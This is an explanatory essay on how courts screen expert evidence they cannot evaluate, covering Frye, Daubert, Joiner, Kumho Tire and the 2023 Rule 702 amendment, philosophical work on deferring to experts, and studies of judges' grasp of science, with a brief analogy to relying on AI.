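# Judges and expert evidence they cannot evaluate: what the courts' record shows about relying on AI

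## What does a judge do as gatekeeper of expert evidence?

Expert evidence is testimony from a witness whose training or experience allows them to give a court an opinion. Other witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard. An engineer may tell a jury why a tyre burst, or a toxicologist whether a chemical caused a cancer. Courts hear experts because judges and jurors lack their knowledge. In many countries, however, a judge who usually knows no more about the subject than the jurors do must first decide whether the evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Lawyers call this task gatekeeping.

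A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system is in a similar position. She may be unable to follow how the system reached its conclusion, but she has to decide whether to act on it and answer for that decision afterwards. Her decision differs from a judge's because she decides whether to treat a patient based on the conclusion, while a judge decides only whether other people may hear it. But judges have faced a version of this problem for more than a century, and few other professions have had to explain so often in writing why they trusted an expert they could not check. Their reasons are public, appeal courts review them, and scholars can later compare them with what the science turned out to show.

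### Who decides what

In a US federal trial, the parties choose their own experts. The party that offers an expert is the proponent of that evidence, and the other side may object to it. If nobody objects, the judge need not make any finding about reliability, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the federal rule on expert testimony. (An advisory committee of judges, lawyers and academics writes these notes to explain rule changes.) If someone does object, the judge rules on admissibility, meaning whether the fact-finder may hear the expert. The fact-finder is the jury, or the judge in a trial without one. It decides how much weight the testimony deserves and what happened.

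The party offering an expert must show that the testimony is reliable, not that it is correct. Two experts who contradict each other can therefore both testify if each uses a sound method, and the jury then chooses between them. For evidence that is shaky but admissible, the usual remedies are cross-examination, opposing witnesses and the judge's instructions on the burden of proof. The committee wrote in 2000 that judges rejected experts only in exceptional cases. But a plaintiff who cannot prove cause without the rejected expert may lose by summary judgment, a ruling that there is nothing for a jury to decide. Trial judges granted summary judgment in all three lawsuits that produced the modern federal law.

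### From Frye to Daubert

The older American approach dates from 1923, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided *Frye v. United States*. The court refused to admit a lie-detection test based on systolic blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph. It held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

Under the Frye test, a judge identifies the field a technique belongs to and asks whether people in that field accept it, rather than assessing the science directly. This is sensible for a judge who cannot evaluate the technique, but it excludes good new work until the field accepts it, and it gives little protection where the field consists mainly of people who practise the technique for a living. Some states, including California, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still use the test.

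Federal courts stopped using the general acceptance test after a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert pointed out that no published study had linked the drug to birth defects in humans. The families' experts relied on laboratory, animal and pharmacological studies and on a new analysis of other researchers' published data. The lower courts ruled for the company because scientists had not generally accepted those methods as a way to show that a drug causes birth defects.

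In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court reversed. Congress had enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and Rule 702 made no mention of general acceptance, so the Court concluded that Frye no longer governed federal trials. It did not leave the matter to juries, however. The trial judge now had to make sure that scientific testimony was both relevant and reliable, and the Court suggested some things to look at. The committee's notes count five:

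- Testing: whether anyone can check the theory or technique against results that might prove it wrong, and whether anyone has. A purely subjective judgment that nobody else can challenge does badly here.
- Peer review and publication: whether other specialists have had the chance to look for mistakes.
- Error rate: how often the technique gives a wrong answer, or could be expected to.
- Standards and controls: whether there are rules for carrying out the technique, and whether anyone keeps to them.
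- General acceptance: the old Frye question, which survives as one consideration among several.

The Court called the inquiry flexible and said that the list was not a checklist. The factors also differ in how much science a judge must evaluate to apply them. A judge can find out from other people whether a technique has appeared in journals or whether a field accepts it, since scientists have already done the evaluating. Relying on an error rate is harder, even though it is a number, because the judge has to ask who measured it and on what sort of cases, and that is already a scientific question. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists.

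After the families won the argument about the rule, the case went back to the appeals court. The judges there complained that they had seen only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", and ruled for Merrell Dow again.

### What Joiner and Kumho Tire added

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that appeals courts must review a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert only for abuse of discretion. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, some of which contained PCBs, a class of hazardous industrial chemicals. He developed lung cancer, and his experts were ready to testify that PCBs had promoted it, although he had also smoked for about eight years. The trial judge excluded the experts, and an appeals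 court reversed her after what it called a particularly stringent review, which the Supreme Court held was too strict. Under the abuse-of-discretion standard, two judges could rule in opposite ways on the same testimony and both rulings could survive appeal. Justice Stevens noted that the Court had not held that it would have been wrong to admit Joiner's experts.

The second part of *Joiner* concerns the step from data to opinion. The experts cited studies in which infant mice developed cancer after massive doses of concentrated PCBs, injected into the stomach or the abdominal cavity. Joiner was an adult whose exposure was far smaller, and he had a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people:

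| Group studied | Why the Court thought it did not support the opinion |
|---|---|
| Workers at an Italian capacitor plant | More lung cancer deaths than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant |
| Workers at a Monsanto PCB plant | A small increase, not statistically significant |
| Norwegian cable workers | A significant increase, but the exposure was to a mineral oil and the study did not mention PCBs |
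| A group in Japan exposed to PCBs | A significant increase, but these people had also eaten toxic rice oil |

The Court said that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. If the "analytical gap" separating the studies from the expert's conclusion is too wide, the judge may exclude the testimony.

This is in tension with *Daubert*, which told judges to assess an expert's methods and not the conclusions. Stevens objected on this ground. Joiner's experts had not claimed that any one study proved their case. They had weighed all the studies together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had taken the studies one at a time and found each insufficient. Stevens asked why the opinion was inadmissible if the method was acceptable. The question is a good one, because a judge who decides whether the data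 support a conclusion is doing much of the expert's job. But if judges lacked that power, an expert could describe a respectable method and then draw almost any conclusion. The rulemakers sided with the majority in 2000, when they required judges to examine how an expert had applied a method to the facts as well as the method itself.

Justice Breyer agreed with the outcome. He conceded that judges are not scientists but did not think this excused them from the task, and he listed help they could use: pretrial hearings where the judge questions the experts, specially trained law clerks, special masters, and independent experts appointed by the court.

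The Bendectin and PCB cases both concerned scientific evidence, and some courts concluded that judges had to screen only that kind. In a case about a burst tyre, an appeals court held that *Daubert* did not cover an engineer who relied on experience. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), because Rule 702 also covers technical and other specialised knowledge, and no clear line separates engineering from science. Every expert must therefore show the same intellectual rigour in court that the field expects outside it. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. A judge may still ask whether others in the trade would accept how he prepares. Trial judges may choose which *Daubert* factors to use, or use different ones, but they must screen the evidence. The Court also noted that general acceptance within a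 field does not help show that testimony is reliable when the field itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

### Rule 702 since December 2023

Under the present rule, the party offering the expert must satisfy the judge that each of five requirements is more likely than not met. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the fact-finder with something in dispute, rest on enough facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

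The amendment of December 2023 wrote that last point into the rule. The version in force since 2000, as quoted in JD Supra's *Doctors, Scientists, Engineers, Oh My*, said only that an expert may testify "if" the conditions hold, not who had to prove them or to what standard. The standard of proof already existed in a separate provision, Rule 104(a), and the committee had mentioned it in its notes in 2000. But a chapter on Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks, points out that *Daubert* refers to it only in a footnote, in the middle of a long discussion of how liberal the federal rules are. Many judges had continued to treat two of the conditions, the sufficiency of the expert's data and the application of the method, as questions of weight for the jury. The committee called those rulings incorrect.

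Once a judge finds it more likely than not that an expert has a sufficient basis, the jury decides how much weight to give the testimony, and can consider that the expert has not read every study on the subject. The judge may not skip that finding and leave the whole question to the jury.

The first draft used the legal phrase "preponderance of the evidence". Bloomberg Law reported in *‘More Likely Than Not,’ New Rule 702 Nearing Approval* that most of the public comments opposed this wording. Some commenters feared that judges would have to ignore inadmissible material when screening an expert, which the law does not require. The committee switched to "more likely than not", which it thought meant the same thing.

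The amendment also changed the last condition, which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the method. It now requires that the expert's opinion go no further than the method and data allow. Forensic testimony was a large part of the reason for the change. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic science for the President's science advisers, asked whether the committee could issue a note with standards for such evidence. Capra replied that a note can only accompany an amendment. The note to the 2023 amendment, as printed in the U.S. Code, says that forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty where their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

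None of this created a new procedure, so it can affect rulings only if judges apply the standard they were already supposed to apply. The rule is also written for human witnesses, and the federal rulemakers have proposed a separate Rule 707 for machine-generated conclusions that no expert presents.

### England and Canada

English law has no statute like Rule 702. In 2005 a House of Commons committee said that judges were not well placed to determine scientific validity without help from scientists, and recommended a gatekeeping test that built on *Daubert*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, drafted such a test and in 2011 recommended that Parliament enact it. The government declined, and since 2014 criminal judges have instead had a list of reliability factors in their practice directions. The Supreme Court of Canada took up the *Daubert* factors in *R.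 v. J.-L.J.* (2000), but warned that the American rules are worded differently. In *White Burgess* (2015) it confirmed that judges should examine the underlying science where it is new, contested or put to a new use. The American rule as written is broader, since it makes reliability a condition for every expert, however familiar the field.

### One opinion, condition by condition

The facts of *Kumho Tire* show how the conditions work, although the Court decided the case under the rule's original wording. In July 1993 a tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out. One passenger died and others suffered severe injuries. The family sued the tyre's maker and distributor, and their expert, Dennis Carlson, concluded that a defect had made the tread separate from the body of the tyre. Suppose the family offered his opinion today.

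Carlson is qualified. He has a master's degree in mechanical engineering and worked at Michelin for ten years, and the trial judge never doubted his credentials. Expert testimony on his subject would also help the jury, since few jurors know why tire treads separate.

His opinion has a weaker basis in fact. He formed his first conclusions from photographs and saw the tyre itself for only a few hours, on the morning of his first deposition. He said he would ideally look at many similar tyres to judge one of the marks properly, but he had not done so. A judge might treat these gaps as affecting only the weight of his evidence, or might treat them as a reason to exclude it.

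Carlson's method was harder to defend. He reasoned that such a separation comes either from a defect or from abuse, meaning driving on the tyre while it was underinflated or overloaded. He expected abuse to leave four signs: extra wear on the shoulder of the tread, a groove near the rim, discoloured sidewalls and marks on the rim flange. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect. Inspecting a tyre by sight and touch is normal, but the record contained no evidence that anyone else in the industry used this two-sign rule, and nobody produced an article that validated it.

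Carlson's application of the method was even worse. The tyre showed all four signs of abuse to some degree, and he dismissed each as insignificant. It also had two badly repaired punctures and bald patches in the tread. When lawyers asked how he could tell an abused tyre from one that merely looked abused, he repeatedly answered that his analysis was subjective. He could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000, yet his conclusion depended on reading much finer differences in wear.

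The family has to show that each condition is more likely than not met, so the judge excludes the opinion because of these gaps. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the same result in 1999. The judge needed to know very little about tyres, because most of the problems were visible in Carlson's own answers, and nobody had to decide whether the tyre was defective. *Joiner* was harder because the judge had to assess for herself whether cancer studies supported the experts who relied on them, and a Supreme Court justice thought she had gone about it the wrong way.

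## When is it reasonable to rely on an expert one cannot evaluate?

The judge in *Joiner* could have taken the experts' word for what the cancer studies showed instead of assessing the studies herself. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means accepting a claim because an expert makes it, without being able to assess the reasons for it. Everybody does this daily, but philosophers and legal scholars disagree about when it is reasonable and how far a court may defer.

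### Why deferring can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons for it. A patient who trusts a cardiologist has evidence that the cardiologist has trained for years and has run the tests, but this evidence adds nothing to the medical case for the diagnosis.

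Hardwig thought that a layperson can reasonably rely on an expert even when the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, cannot judge other people's research and does not understand the result. If beliefs based on an expert's word were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. The layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right to him.

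Scientists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through millions of pictures to isolate 47 events involving charmed particles. One of them told Hardwig that no single university could have done the experiment, and many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. For Hardwig, this means either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that the team knows it and no member does.

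Hardwig also conceded that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Asking the right questions may expose a fraud, but only an obvious one. Carlson, the tyre expert in *Kumho Tire*, revealed the weakness of his case under questioning, but most experts with a weak case will hide it better. Asking other experts about the first one only lengthens the chain of reliance. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thought the layperson should either suspend belief or admit that the choice has no rational basis.

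Many trials start with experts who disagree, since each side brings its own. The burden of proof lets courts suspend belief. If the fact-finder cannot tell which expert is right, the party that had to prove the point loses. But this rule doesn't help the fact-finder decide whether there is a good reason to choose one expert over the other.

### What a layperson can go on

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) objected to Hardwig's description of lay trust as blind. He asked whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can, without becoming an expert, have good reasons to trust one of them more. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, and track records, and how many other experts agree with them.

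A court mostly sees an expert's arguments. Much of their content is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check it. The novice usually cannot tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But if he sees one expert answer every objection while her opponent never manages to, that is some sign that she knows more. Relying on this sign is risky because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Goldman cites a warning by the legal scholar Scott Brewer that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay high prices for it, as they do in litigation.

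A degree or licence shows that earlier experts judged its holder competent, so it is only as reliable as their judgment. If a whole profession has little expertise, its credentials are weak evidence of competence. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, even though their profession valued credentials highly.

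An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman reports a comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' studies may still have been right, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, but a novice who knows only who paid for two conflicting studies has a reason to prefer the nonprofit's. In court, however, both experts often have interests that damage their credibility. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to notice, because comparing its members does not reveal it. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders in order to win funding.

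Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. He argued that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present answer may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose an engine fault can see whether the engine runs after the mechanic has repaired it. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there were thousands of possible answers, probably knows something that the novice does not. The novice can then extend some trust to the people this expert has trained or recommends.

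This test requires no explanation from the expert, so it could also apply to an AI system that cannot give one, though whether a good record would then be enough is a separate question. The record is also hard to get. Goldman points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. In many fields, the right answer never becomes clear. An examiner who says that two marks came from the same source may never learn whether they did, and a conviction does not settle it, because the jury may have relied on the examiner's testimony.

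### The arithmetic of agreement

That leaves agreement among experts. Goldman showed that a majority means little until one knows how its members came to agree. If a guru's followers all repeat what he believes, for example, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word.

Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone testifies, and that an expert gives the right answer 80% of the time whether the claim is true or not. If she says that it is true, the odds become 4 to 1, because she is four times as likely to say so when it is true (80%) as when it is false (20%). If two equally accurate experts independently reach the same answer, each multiplies the odds by four again, to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. But if the other two copy the first expert, they would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

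Most real experts are somewhere in between. Suppose the second and third experts each copy the first one half of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. When the first expert rightly says the claim is true, each of them agrees 90% of the time. When she wrongly says so, each still agrees 60% of the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5.

| How three experts came to agree | Odds that they are right | Probability |
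|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Two copied the first half of the time | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two always copied the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Under Goldman's general condition, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to share the first expert's belief when it is true than when it is false. He can start from the first expert's reasons, and his agreement adds evidence if he looks hard for flaws she never considered and finds none. Even if he follows her only 40% of the time, his agreement adds nothing if he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

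David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he thinks that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion clearly counts in at least one kind of case. If a surgeon's colleagues have watched her operate and all take her advice, their choice is evidence that she is good, even if none of them has examined the patient. Goldman's condition can allow for this, since people who pick reliable leaders will more often be following someone who is right. But the example means that one cannot dismiss an opinion merely because it is second-hand.

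The calculation also assumes that nobody picked the three experts because they agree, but a party to a lawsuit picks its experts for that reason. It can approach ten specialists and call the three who support its case, and the jury may never hear about the other seven. The number of witnesses on one side is therefore poor evidence of what specialists in the field think, even when each witness has worked independently and honestly.

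### Brewer's argument against the courts

Hardwig and Goldman were writing about laypeople in general. In 1998 Scott Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, applied the problem to judges and juries and reached a much harsher conclusion. He asked readers to imagine that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles has really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that someone proposes to settle the matter by having twelve people who are not mathematicians listen to both sides and decide. Nobody who cared about the truth would choose this procedure, yet American courts use something disturbingly close to it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

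1. Most judges and jurors do not know enough science to apply it themselves, so they have to defer to expert witnesses.
2. In litigated cases the experts almost always contradict one another, so judges and jurors also have to choose whom to defer to.
3. To make that choice on grounds that bear on the truth, a person has to understand the aims and methods of science in a fairly demanding sense.
4. Judges and jurors lack this understanding. They go by credentials, reputation and demeanour instead.
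5. A choice made in this way is epistemically arbitrary, meaning that the person making it has no adequate reason to think that the chosen expert is the one who is right.
6. A finding that depends heavily on such a choice is often arbitrary too, and an arbitrary finding is not legally justified.

The last step rests on a principle that Brewer calls intellectual due process. Due process requires a court to treat people fairly before it takes away their money or freedom. Brewer argued that legal systems are already committed to an intellectual version of it, which requires that the reasoning behind a decision not be arbitrary. A judge who chose between two experts by tossing a coin would violate this principle even if the expert chosen was right. If he is correct, courts routinely violate their own principles.

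Brewer's argument is weakest where it infers that a choice between experts based on credentials and demeanour is arbitrary. Even a poor sign can be some evidence of who is right, and an expert's lack of a stake in the outcome is a relevant reason to prefer that expert. But litigation makes these signs less useful, because each side looks for a witness with an impressive career and a calm manner. By the time the two experts reach the courtroom, they may differ in little except how well they perform. Brewer's conclusion seems too strong as a claim about all lay reliance on experts, but it is much harder to reject for a trial in which two distinguished, well-paid witnesses disagree about something the jury cannot follow.

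Brewer's argument also applies to some gatekeeping decisions more than others. The judge in *Kumho Tire* could exclude Carlson's testimony because of Carlson's own answers, but deciding *Joiner* required the kind of judgment that Brewer thinks a layperson cannot make.

Other scholars accepted Brewer's principle but disagreed with him about why courts fall short of it. In *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, Erica Beecher-Monas (2000) argued that many judges ignore the science and use rules of convenience that have little scientific justification. They then exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence, which denies litigants intellectual due process. Judges could correct the problem she describes by doing the work the Supreme Court has assigned them, whereas the problem Brewer describes would remain even if they put in a great deal of effort. Researchers have tried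 to measure how much science judges understand with surveys.

Gustavo Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, reviewed the proposals of Goldman, Brewer and the philosopher Ward Jones and found no criterion, or set of criteria, that would let a non-expert decide rationally in every case. He did not conclude that all such decisions are arbitrary. He argued that testimony is reliable for different reasons in different settings, and that people should stop looking for a single solution. This seems right, but it doesn't much help a judge who has to rule soon.

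In *Expertise on Trial*, James Dillon (2018) accepted that only someone with expertise in a field can judge competently within it. If individual judges or jurors must have that expertise, either they must know everything or each branch of science needs its own court. Dillon rejected both options and proposed that the court as an institution should hold the knowledge, much as Hardwig's team of physicists did. The federal courts would employ staff scientists, whom he called scientific adjuncts. They would have legal authority to decide pretrial questions that need scientific expertise, and would testify at trial.

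The plan would address the problem of parties choosing experts who agree with them. But the judge would still be unable to check the adjunct, and somebody would have to choose the adjuncts and decide which fields deserve one. A toxicologist on the court's staff could have helped in *Joiner*. It is less clear what would happen if the staff scientist belonged to one of two schools that disagreed about the question in the case.

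### Deferring only as far as the evidence goes

In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (2016), the legal scholar Tony Ward distinguished strong from weak deference to experts and argued that courts should use only the weak kind. Under strong deference, a juror adopts the expert's belief and holds it as firmly as the expert does. Under weak deference, the juror treats the expert's opinion as evidence and gives it more or less weight depending on how good the juror's own reasons are for thinking the expert reliable. Hardwig's critics often don't make this distinction and treat deference as something a person either does or does not do.

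The difference is clearest when the expert is very confident. Ward describes *R v Dallagher*, an English murder case in which a witness who claimed expertise in the new field of ear-print comparison told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. A juror who deferred strongly would have become as convinced as the witness. But nothing known about ear prints at the time gave the jury grounds to be sure that his confidence was justified. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, although it approved the terms in which the witness had given his evidence. The prosecution collapsed after DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's.

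Ward argues that an expert's being more likely than a juror to be right does not justify strong deference, because the expert may still not be likely enough to be right. If an untrained guess is right half the time and an expert is right 60% of the time, the juror does better to go with the expert than to guess, but nobody should go to prison on a 60% chance. Ward also thinks Hardwig drew the wrong lesson from the fact that people need experts to check other experts. Hardwig concluded that everyone must trust somebody in the end, while Ward sees it as a reason to be less sure of what the experts say.

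Strong deference can appeal to the person deciding. Ward quotes a psychological study of Dutch child abuse trials, in which professional judges decide the facts, often with little evidence apart from the child's account. A confident expert resolves the judges' dilemma and relieves them of some of the responsibility.

Weak deference requires the juror to know something about how reliable the expert is, and usually the expert has to supply that information. Ward finds the classic statement of this in *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*, a Scottish case about a bungalow that cracked while contractors were blasting a sewer. The city's engineer applied a published formula and said the house was too far away for the blasting to have damaged it. No expert contradicted him. The judge still found for Mr Davie, because the cracks had appeared at the time of the blasting. The city appealed, arguing that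 the judge was not entitled to reject the only expert evidence. Lord Cooper rejected that argument, saying that experts must give the court "the necessary scientific criteria for testing the accuracy of their conclusions", so that the judge or jury can form an independent judgment.

In 1993 two American legal scholars, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, described the choice facing courts as one between education and deference. In education, the expert explains enough for the fact-finders to reason their own way to a conclusion, while in deference they accept the expert's conclusion. Lord Cooper was asking for education, but the judge in *Davie* learned fairly little. He could not have worked out the formula himself and had to take much of it on trust. He could understand, however, that only one relevant experiment seemed to exist and that the building in it was probably sturdier than a bungalow.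 That was enough to show him that the formula did not rule out what the other evidence suggested.

Limited education of this kind is realistic in many trials. A jury can learn that a study used infant mice and massive doses, even if it cannot learn epidemiology in a week. It may still be unable to judge how much the differences between the study and the case matter, and then it has to defer to somebody.

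A verbal summary from the expert may not tell the jury enough to decide how far to defer. In *R v T*, an English case about a shoe mark, the expert used a set form of words to express the strength of his evidence. He based the wording on a calculation that depended heavily on which database of shoes he used, and he did not explain the calculation to the jury. The defence lawyers did not know which database he had used and cross-examined him with figures that were considerably worse for their client. The Court of Appeal criticised the lack of explanation. It also said that such calculations should not be used at all, which dismayed many statisticians. Ward thinks the court was right to worry that numbers would give the expert undue authority but chose a poor remedy. He would decide whether to admit the evidence by asking whether it gives the jury a sufficient basis for deciding how far to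 rely on it.

### Asking what the experts believe

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks all this asks too much of courts. In *Embracing Deference*, Cheng, Currier and Hampton (2023) start from a puzzle that the American judge Learned Hand posed long before *Daubert*. Hand argued that a jury needs experts because it does not understand their subject, so it cannot be competent to choose between them. Cheng, Currier and Hampton add that the same is true of a judge acting as gatekeeper. In their view, *Daubert* was a mistake, and courts should ask a different question.

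Cheng proposed the consensus rule in 2022. As the sociologist Robert Evans summarises it, courts would ask whether the relevant expert community believes that a chemical causes a disease, rather than whether it does. Cheng claims that laypeople can reliably answer the question about belief because it concerns what a group of people think. The rule brings back general acceptance from the Frye test but uses it differently. According to *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024), gatekeeping would disappear, and judges and juries would have to follow the consensus in their verdicts.

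Deferring to the consensus of experts has advantages in a case like *Joiner*. Dillon retells the story with an electrician called Bob and stipulates that most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans. A jury could find that out without understanding the mouse studies, and the views of the two experts Bob's lawyers had found would matter much less. But like *Frye*, this approach would deal poorly with good work that the field has not yet accepted. A consensus about a chemical also doesn't establish whether it harmed a particular person, and the community of experts will rarely have an opinion about that.

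Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* (2022) objects that four Supreme Court cases and a major revision of Rule 702 supported gatekeeping. That shows how much law Cheng would have to change, but not that he is wrong. Evans would keep an admissibility hearing, where judges would use the consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony should carry.

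A more serious difficulty arises in fields whose only experts are the people who practise them. Suppose the court in *Dallagher* had asked whether the relevant community believed that ear prints can identify people. If that community consists of those who compare ear prints for a living, the answer is almost certainly yes. The jury would then have answered Cheng's question correctly but learned almost nothing about whether ear prints can identify people. Ward points out that in forensic science and psychology, experts may certify one another and appear to agree although nobody has rigorously tested the field's main assumptions. Courts may find this very difficult to discover.

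Agreement among examiners is weaker evidence when they share a method that may be flawed. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the method reports a match whatever the truth, and that otherwise each examiner independently gets the right answer 80% of the time. If the odds of a true match are even to begin with, three examiners who all report one raise the probability to about 84%, compared with 98.5% if their errors were fully independent. With ten examiners who all report a match, the probability is only about 66%, and with twenty it is about 52%. Examiners who are each wrong one time in five should sometimes disagree, so when all twenty report a match, the most likely explanation is that the method is flawed. These figures are invented, but unanimous agreement will eventually become weaker evidence as more examiners are added wherever a shared flaw of this kind is possible and individual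 examiners are known to make mistakes.

One could define the community more broadly, to include statisticians and research scientists who do not earn their living from the method, but then somebody has to decide who belongs. Sheila Jasanoff's essay *Science, Common Sense & Judicial Power in U.S. Courts* quotes Judge Jed Rakoff, who said of general acceptance that the question is always "what's the relevant group". It also quotes Chief Justice Rehnquist, who asked at the *Kumho Tire* hearing who else believed the tyre expert's theory. Rehnquist's question is useful only if the answer includes people outside the expert's own circle.

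In a closed field, then, choosing the group largely decides the outcome, and under Cheng's rule someone would still have to make that choice. Choosing the group is easier than evaluating the science. A judge without laboratory training can ask whether anyone in the group would gain by proving the method wrong, or whether its members have ever been tested on cases with known answers. But the judge has to know to ask these questions and be able to recognise a bad answer.

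## How well do judges understand the science they screen?

When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court, the judges called themselves "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses", in a passage that Hans and Saks (2018) quote in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*. This lack of training starts before law school in the United States, where only 6.6% of law school applicants in 2023 had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, according to Faigman (2025) in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*. But a judge without a science degree may still be able to spot a bad study, so researchers have tested judges directly.

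### What judges could explain

In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) asked 400 state judges how useful they found the *Daubert* factors, what they thought the factors meant and how they might apply them. The random sample was designed to represent state judges as a whole. The response rate was 71% for a telephone interview and 81% for a second set of questions, which judges could answer by telephone or post.

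The judges overwhelmingly supported gatekeeping, whichever admissibility test their state used. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% a clear understanding of error rate.

Falsifiability is part of the testing factor. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A judge considering an error rate has to ask which kind of error the rate measures, because a method that rarely misses a true match may still report many false ones.

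The figures depend on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. They counted only judges who showed a clear understanding, so the other 95% or so may include some with a vague or half-right idea. Falsifiability is also a philosopher's word, and a judge who has never heard it can still ask experts how they would find out if they were wrong. The result for error rate is harder to excuse, because the phrase is ordinary and judges need to know the rate.

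The judges disagreed about which *Daubert* factors mattered most, but they gave more weight to general acceptance, which requires them to know the least science. Their ability to apply the factors had little to do with which kinds of evidence they called scientific. Gatowski and colleagues concluded that the judges had learned the rhetoric of *Daubert* rather than its substance.

Judges also make mistakes with probability. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, and that the culprit could be anyone in a city of a million people. About ten innocent residents will share the culprit's profile. If the police find a matching man by searching a database, and there is no other evidence, the chance that he left the DNA is about 1 in 11. Someone who commits the inversion fallacy would instead put the chance of his innocence at 1 in 100,000, confusing the probability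 of a match if he is innocent with the probability that he is innocent if he matches.

Steiner-Dillon (2019), in *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, reports that 40% of the judges in one study committed a form of this fallacy, compared with between 3% and about 17% of mock jurors in three experiments. The tasks differed, and Steiner-Dillon doubts that judges are worse than jurors, but he sees no sign that they are better.

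### Whether judges notice a bad study

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, had judges read a description of an expert's psychological research and decide whether to admit it. Some versions described a valid study, and others contained a planted flaw: a missing control group, which left nothing to compare the results with; a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result; or the possibility that the experimenter had influenced the outcome. The versions also differed in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

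Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and it made no difference whether the study was valid or had been published. If parties offered 100 sound studies and 100 flawed ones, judges who admitted 17% of each would let the jury hear 17 of each. The jury would hear less expert evidence, but it would be no better on average than what the parties had offered.

The judges' decisions correlated with how valid they thought the study was, so they did consider validity, but they were bad at detecting it. Their decisions also correlated with how well they thought jurors could evaluate scientific evidence, and with how well they expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose flaws.

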